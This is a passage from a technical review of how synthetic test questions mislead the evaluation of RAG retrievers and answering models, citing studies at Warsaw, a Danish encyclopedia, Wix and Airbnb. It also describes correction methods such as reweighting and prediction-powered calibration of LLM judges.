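The effect of adding BM25 to embedding search went in opposite directions in the two studies:

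| System and measure | Gain from adding BM25, synthetic questions | Gain from adding BM25, users' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, Hit@5 | +4.7 points | −1.8 points |
| Denmark, coverage | about +5.0 (keywords) and at most +0.8 (natural questions) | +9.6 points |

Part of the contrast comes from how the two systems were measured. In Denmark, hybrid search merges the results of two searches, so it returns something whenever either one does, and its coverage can't fall below that of embedding search. In Warsaw, a page found by BM25 can push the right page out of the top five. But some of the Danish gain comes from relevant documents. If only queries whose sources the judge rated at least 4 out of 5 count as covered, hybrid search still leads embedding search on real queries, by 56.9% to 48.5%.

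The rest probably comes from the documents and from what people type. An encyclopedia has an article for each subject, and many users type the subject's name. The BM25 formula used earlier for the Harrow Bridge gives a name found in 3 of 240,000 passages a weight of 11.1. A faculty website doesn't have a page for each thing a student might name. "Session" and "exam" may each occur in 100 of its 1,000 passages, which gives them a weight of only 2.3. (These counts are invented.) A two-word query can therefore work very well for word matching in one collection and be nearly useless in another.

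Synthetic questions differ in the same way. The Warsaw ones are long and contain words from the page that answers them. The Danish ones also start from an article, but a model had to vary their structure and the type of information they ask for, and the rewriting added general descriptions that many articles share. Whether BM25 helps with a question depends on whether the question contains words that are rare in the collection and present in the right document. The question's length and the fact that a model wrote it are poor guides to this.

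### Customer questions at Wix

*WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) allows the same kind of comparison for a third company, the website builder Wix. It provides three test sets for Wix's help centre. One has 200 real customer queries with answers by support experts. Another has 200 questions that a language model distilled from customers' chats with a support bot, which experts then checked. GPT-4o wrote the questions in the third set, one for each of the help centre's 6,221 articles.

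The synthetic set doesn't reflect the uneven demand for articles. About a third of the articles describe features that Wix doesn't support and invite customers to vote for them, so about a third of the synthetic questions come from such articles. None of the synthetic questions needs more than one article, while 27% of real customers' questions do.

The researchers measured retrieval by context recall, an LLM judge's rating from 0 to 1 of how much of the reference answer's essential information the retrieved passages contain:

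| Retriever | Customers' queries | Distilled from chats | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Embedding search | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Embedding search is ahead on all three sets, so the synthetic questions rank the two retrievers correctly. But its lead falls from 8 points on customers' queries to about 2 on the synthetic questions. That is close to the noise in the judge, whose scores for identical search results vary by a point between runs. A team with only the synthetic set could reasonably conclude that the two retrievers were equally good and choose the cheaper one. As in Warsaw, synthetic questions make word matching look better than it is for users.

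Unlike the Warsaw and Danish studies, this one also compares answering models. The table gives their scores with embedding search, from an LLM judge that compares each answer with the reference and from word-level F1:

| Answering model | Judge, customers' queries | Judge, synthetic | F1, customers' queries | F1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
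| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

GPT-4o scores highest with the judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores highest on F1, on both customers' queries and synthetic questions. On customers' queries, GPT-4o has the lowest F1. For this team, the choice of measure would have mattered more than the choice of questions.

The synthetic set is less reliable for ranking systems below first place. With the judge's scores, τ between the two rankings is 0.33. GPT-4o mini trails GPT-4o by six points on customers' queries but by only one on the synthetic questions, so a team considering the smaller model to save money would see almost no loss in quality. GPT-4o also wrote the synthetic questions and served as the judge, which may have helped both OpenAI models, although GPT-4o leads on customers' queries as well. The researchers ran each combination only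 once, and the models are now old.

### Why the choice looked safe at Pegasystems

These findings seem to conflict with those of van Elburg and colleagues, who got mostly similar results from synthetic and human questions when they varied the retriever. The main reason is that the Pegasystems study changed only how many passages the retriever returned, while the Warsaw and Danish studies compared ways of matching questions to documents, which depend much more on a question's wording.

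The Warsaw data allow a comparison similar to the Pegasystems one. Going from five retrieved pages to ten can't lower the hit rate on either kind of question, so the two sets can't rank these settings in opposite orders. But the gain is only 1.4 to 2.4 points on the synthetic questions, compared with 3.6 to 4.9 on the students'. A team using the synthetic questions to decide whether five extra pages were worth the added cost would underestimate their value to users, much as the Danish team would have misjudged the value of HyDE.

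The human questions also differed. The Pegasystems study used only answerable questions that an expert had approved, whereas the Danish queries came straight from the logs. This difference can't explain the Warsaw result, because Kucia and Gawlik also computed hit rates only for questions with a source page.

Research by the vector-database company Chroma fits the same explanation. In *Generative Benchmarking*, Hong, Troynikov and colleagues compared embedding models on users' queries to the technical support bot of Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, and on synthetic queries about the same documentation. They filtered out documents that users were unlikely to ask about and gave the model that wrote the synthetic queries examples of real ones. They report that Recall@10 was close on the two sets. They tested only embedding models, so the comparison doesn't cover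 the choice between word matching and embedding search that went wrong in Warsaw.

Most teams have only the synthetic set, so they can't compare it with questions from their own users. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026), for example, compares retrieval methods for a company's support knowledge base using only questions generated with Ragas. It describes them as resembling real support interactions and cites the original Ragas paper, in which Es and colleagues tested their scoring methods against human judgement.

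## Correcting or calibrating a synthetic test set

A team without real questions can try to make its synthetic ones more like those its users will ask, or it can keep the questions as they are and correct the scores. Each published method addresses a different part of the mismatch between synthetic and real questions, and few have been tested against questions from real users.

### Setting the mix in advance

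The organisers of the LiveRAG challenge, a competition linked to the SIGIR 2025 conference on information retrieval, used DataMorgana to set the mix of questions and users before the model wrote anything. They defined seven groups of question categories and four user types (novice, expert, researcher and journalist). Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *SIGIR 2025*, report that 25 teams each answered 500 questions within two hours. All searched the same 15 million web documents and used the same answering model, so they competed mainly on retrieval and prompting.

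An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the answers. It split each reference answer into claims and sorted them into direct, useful and useless ones. A system's answer earned 1 for each direct or useful claim it supported, 0 for each it left out and −1 for each it contradicted. The judge also sorted the claims in the system's own answer. Two scores followed:

coverage = 0.7 × average over direct claims + 0.3 × average over useful claims

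relatedness = direct claims in the answer / (direct + useless claims in the answer)

Correctness is the harmonic mean of the two, rescaled to run from −1 to 2. A short answer that supports every direct claim but omits the useful ones still gets a coverage of 0.7, so brevity lowers the score far less than under ROUGE-L.

The best teams scored 1.20 and 1.23 in the two sessions, while the same answering model without retrieval scored 0.34 and 0.31. More than a dozen annotators then graded the answers of the 13 leading teams by hand on 105 questions that both sessions shared. Their combined grades correlated at 0.88 with the judge's scores, and the same four teams led both lists. The full rankings agreed less well, with a τ of only 0.56 calculated from the published scores. The correlation is high largely because those four teams were well ahead of the rest.

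The annotators checked the judge by grading answers against DataMorgana's reference answers, and the report describes no test of whether real users would ask the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote the questions and the references. One sample question was which solar cycles a particular temperature study identified, an odd thing to ask without having seen the study.

The organisers' closest comparison with users is a table of linguistic diversity in the later dataset paper. Carmel and colleagues report an average of 15.3 words for the LiveRAG questions and 9.0 for a sample of the Google searches in Natural Questions. The LiveRAG questions were longer although the configuration included a category for search queries of under seven words. A team could raise the probability of that category to match its own users, but it would first have to know how they write.

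### Estimating how hard each question is

The dataset also gives each question a difficulty score. The two sessions had different teams and mostly different questions, so average scores from one session were not comparable with those from the other. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, solves this by estimating the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the version that Carmel and colleagues use, the probability that a system with skill θ answers a question correctly is

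p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. With a = 1, a system of skill 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. With a = 2, those chances become 88% and 12%. Software searches for the values that best fit all the observed scores.

The resulting difficulties have a correlation of −0.97 with the average score on each question, so in practice the method mostly puts those averages on a common scale. It still helps show how a team's settings affect scores. Questions that need two documents were clearly harder than the rest. Keyword searches were harder than full questions, wording far from the document was harder than wording close to it, and novices' questions were slightly harder than experts'. Most differences between categories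 were not statistically significant, but in these last three comparisons the harder kind of question was the one real users often type.

The difficulty scores may partly reflect the weaknesses of the answering model, since all the competing systems used the same one. A wrong reference answer also makes a question look very hard, because every good system loses points on it. And a difficulty scale for synthetic questions doesn't show where users' questions would fall on it unless the same systems answer those too.

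### Imitating real questions

A team that has a few genuine queries can show them to the question-writing model as examples. *SearchArt* (2026), by a team at Huawei Cloud, describes one way to do this:

1. The developers put a search assistant online, and users ask it whatever they want and rate the answers.
2. Annotators keep realistic queries that need substantial searching and whose answers satisfied the user.
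3. A model writes new questions with the kept queries as examples.
4. Annotators remove questions that sound artificial, and a model's own attempts at answering expose those that are too easy or give inconsistent answers.

These filters make sense for training a search agent, which is Huawei's purpose. In a test set, step 2 would cause the same problem as a round-trip filter. It keeps only queries that the existing assistant handled well, so it leaves out questions on which a better system could show an improvement. Step 4 would also remove simple lookups, which make up much of what people ask.

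*CASTLE* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports Airbnb's test of how closely imitation reproduces real queries. Before launch, Airbnb collected about 500 queries by giving people a travel scenario and asking what they would type to find accommodation. It generated several synthetic sets and later compared them with 7,165 queries from real users. The last column below gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of query length, which is 0 when they are identical and has no upper limit.

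| Query set | Average words | Share with one or two words | Divergence from real queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 4.4 | 34.9% | |
| Survey | 7.2 | 15.6% | 0.15 |
| Synthetic, no examples | 6.0 | 0% | 9.51 |
| Synthetic, survey queries as examples | 6.0 | 0% | 9.33 |
| Synthetic, pairs of listings, no examples | 16.4 | 0% | 12.91 |
| Synthetic, pairs of listings and survey queries | 6.2 | 3.9% | 1.01 |
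| Synthetic, pairs of listings and real queries | 5.5 | 8.1% | 0.75 |

Examples alone barely helped. Nearly all the resulting queries had three to eight words, whatever the examples looked like. Results improved much more when the model also saw two listings, one that a guest had booked and one that drew less interest, and had to write a query that suited the first better. But the prompt for this version also forbade exact city names and Airbnb's own jargon, and often told the model to keep the structure of a given survey query, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs.

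Even the best synthetic set had far too few very short queries. Where a real user typed "cabin", the model wrote "cozy mountain cabin near ski resort". Hussain and Nielbo saw a similar problem at the Danish encyclopedia when they had a model shorten synthetic questions to keywords. The resulting queries had richer wording than users type.

The survey queries were closer in length to real ones than any the model generated from them. A team with 500 genuine queries might therefore get a better test by using them directly. However, a synthetic question comes with its source passage and a reference answer, whereas someone has to find both for a real one. Airbnb needed a large number of queries and generates about 10,000 a day, partly to train its ranking models. It also measured those models' accuracy on synthetic queries, so the study doesn't show whether more realistic queries lead to a better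 choice of system.

The most convincing use of real queries so far is the tip-of-the-tongue research by He and colleagues, who used them to choose between prompts by how well each reproduced the human ranking. A team that tries this should hold back some real queries for checking the finished set, because queries already used as examples or to choose the prompt will make the set look more realistic than it is.

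### Reweighting by question type

If the problem with a synthetic test set is its mix of question types, a team can keep the questions and change how much each type counts. It scores the system on each type separately, then averages the scores, weighting each by that type's share of its users' questions.

Suppose system A scores 0.9 on lookups and 0.6 on questions that need reasoning. A synthetic set with 95% lookups gives it 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.885. If only 60% of users' questions are lookups, the score falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. Reweighting can also change the ranking:

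| System | Lookups | Reasoning | 95/5 mix | 60/40 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.885 | 0.780 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.855 | 0.816 |

A is the better choice as long as lookups make up more than about 79% of what users ask.

Survey researchers call this post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) applies it to test prompts that a model rewrote in different people's styles. The rewriting failed more often on hard prompts, which left too many easy ones, so the researchers grouped the prompts by difficulty and restored each group's original share of the total. They knew these shares exactly because they had the original dataset. A RAG team has to estimate the shares from a sample of users' questions, but small errors have little effect. With 100 real questions, an estimated share of 60% has a standard error of about five points, and an error of that size would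 shift system A's score by only 1.5 points.

Having too few questions of one type is a bigger problem. If 5% of a 200-question set were reasoning questions, those ten questions would carry 40% of the weight, and the standard error of A's score would rise from about two points to about six. Synthetic questions are cheap to produce, so it is better to generate 100 of each type and apply the weights afterwards, which reduces the standard error to under three points.

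Reweighting fixes the mix of types but not the style within a type. If every synthetic lookup names the right document and users' lookups don't, the 0.9 is too high, and so is any average that includes it. In Warsaw, the drop in Hit@5 persisted after Kucia and Gawlik controlled for topic, so giving each topic its correct weight would not have removed it. Reweighting also can't help with a type that is missing altogether, such as the academic calendar, which was absent from the Warsaw synthetic set.

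### Calibrating the judge with human labels

Other corrections deal with errors by the LLM judge. The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which combines a large set of answers scored only by the judge with a small set that people have scored too:

corrected score = judge's average on unlabelled items − (judge's average on labelled items − human average on labelled items)

Suppose the judge gives a system an average score of 0.80 on several thousand unlabelled answers. On 150 answers that people have also labelled, the judge's average is 0.82 and the human average is 0.74. The judge scores answers 0.08 too high on average, so the corrected score is 0.72.

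A team could use the human average of 0.74, which has a standard error of about 3.6 points. If the judge and the annotators disagree on 12% of the labelled answers, the corrected score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, because the judge's average bias can be estimated more precisely than the system's quality. If they disagree on 30%, the standard error rises to about 4.4 points, and the team would do better to use the human average alone.

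A refinement avoids this by multiplying both of the judge's averages by a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the example gives 0.72, at λ = 0.5 it gives 0.73, and at λ = 0 it gives the human average. Software picks the λ with the smallest expected error. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested this method on product search at Amazon. With 30 human-labelled queries and 60,000 judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, the standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50 points. About 3,000 judged queries did nearly as well, so beyond a certain point judging more queries barely reduces the error.

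Divekar also ranked three versions of a live search system, using 100 human labels and 8,400 judgements. A live trial with customers confirmed the order, and the winner raised daily sales by about 4%. The judge alone could not tell the versions apart, probably because it compressed the scores near the top as well as inflating them. Divekar attributes the failure to similar inflation of all the scores, but equal inflation would not change the gaps between systems. Subtracting the same correction from every candidate's score likewise improves the scores without changing the ranking. To correct a ranking, a team needs labels that show the judge's bias on each candidate.

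*The RAT* (2026) added 500 or 5,000 items labelled by GPT-4o-mini to 200 labelled by humans. GPT-4o-mini often accepted wrong items, so each of its labels carried little information. The paper concluded that large numbers of such labels can't replace even a modest amount of human annotation.

#### What ARES tested

ARES, by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, uses synthetic questions to train judges rather than to test RAG systems, so its results are not evidence for synthetic test sets. A language model writes questions and answers from a collection's passages, along with deliberately wrong answers, and pairs some questions with the wrong passages. Small models learn from these to recognise relevant passages and good answers. They then score RAG systems on other questions, and prediction-powered inference uses a few hundred human labels to correct the scores.

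ARES ranked nine mock systems for each of six existing datasets. The systems were made by mixing correct and incorrect passages or answers so that their success rates ran from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. The rankings had an average τ of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for ARES's judges without the correction.

The result depends heavily on the number of human labels. The table shows τ for judging whether a passage is relevant to the question, on Natural Questions and two reading-comprehension datasets:

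| Human labels | Natural Questions | MultiRC | ReCoRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (judge alone) | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 300 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues give 150 labels as the minimum. But on these three datasets, the judge alone ranked the systems better than ARES did with 150 labels, and ARES needed 300 to match it. The correction from a small labelled set is probably too noisy to rank systems only 2.5 points apart. ARES also uses the labels to decide when to stop training the judges, which may add to the effect. Replacing the human labels with 500 from GPT-4 lowered τ by 0.05 to 0.30 in most settings.

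ARES did about as well on ten real RAG systems, with an average τ above 0.9, again on questions from existing datasets. These results show that synthetic questions can be good enough to train a judge, but ARES never tested whether the same systems would rank alike on synthetic and human questions.

#### When the labelled questions are real and the rest are synthetic

The formula corrects the judge's bias but not the difference between synthetic and real questions, even when the labelled answers are to real users' questions. Suppose the judge's average is 0.80 on a large synthetic set and 0.63 on 150 users' questions, where human labels average 0.55. The formula gives 0.80 − (0.63 − 0.55) = 0.72, but the system's score with users is about 0.55. The remaining error of about 0.17 is the difference between the judge's averages on the two sets. Divekar therefore requires both sets to come from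 the same distribution.

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) combines a small real dataset with a large synthetic one while controlling the error rate, even when the quality of the synthetic data is unknown. It still needs some real data for the task at hand. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) proposes learning from earlier tasks that had both kinds of data. For example, a company might know the gap between synthetic and real scores for 19 older assistants. If the new assistant is no different in kind from those, there is only a 1 in 20 chance that its gap will be the largest of the 20. Few organisations have such a record, and a first assistant for a new group of users may well be different in kind.

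### Checking against a small real sample

All these corrections need some knowledge of real questions, and a small sample can supply a surprising amount. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users before launch and comparing them with the synthetic set on four points:

- the topics people ask about
- the length of the questions
- the source pages that answer them
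- the share that no single page answers

The first two need no annotation beyond sorting questions into topics. For the other two, someone who knows the documents has to match each question to a page, but doesn't have to write a reference answer.

The four comparisons shouldn't be reduced to one. *ESDAE*, a framework for comparing synthetic test data for AI agents with real records, separately checks instructions, tool use, final outputs and the resulting evaluation scores. In tests that deliberately introduced common faults into synthetic data, no single measure was enough to describe its quality.

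A sample of this size would have exposed the main problems in Warsaw. A synthetic question was longer than a student's in at least 92% of all possible pairs, so a handful of questions would have revealed the difference. With 100 questions, a team would have estimated the share without a source page, which was 49%, to within about ten percentage points. Rare topics are harder to catch. A topic that accounts for 2% of users' questions has a 36% chance of being absent from a sample of 50, and a 13% chance with 100.

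Such a sample is too small to rank close competitors. If half of 100 questions have no source page, Hit@5 is computed on the other 50, and each hit is worth two percentage points. Hybrid search's 4.7-point lead on the Warsaw synthetic questions would then amount to two or three questions.

Kucia and Gawlik also advise choosing the retriever to suit the real questions. Word matching helped with short queries in Denmark but not in Warsaw, so query length alone is not enough to decide which retriever to use. It would be better to run the candidate retrievers on the sample and read the results question by question, to see whether users' words occur in the right documents.

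The way a team collects the sample affects it too. Survey fatigue may have shortened the Warsaw questions, but Airbnb's survey queries tended to be longer than real ones, with 27.6% having nine words or more, compared with 10.0% of real queries. The length of survey questions is therefore an uncertain guide to the length of real ones. The 322 Warsaw questions also came from only 89 people, so they carry less information than 322 independent questions would. Asking 100 people for one question each would be better than asking 25 people for four each.

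Live queries can replace the survey after launch. Wei and colleagues sample real traffic in four bands of query length, so that one- and two-word searches are always included, and add up to 200 queries a week to the examples that guide their synthetic queries.
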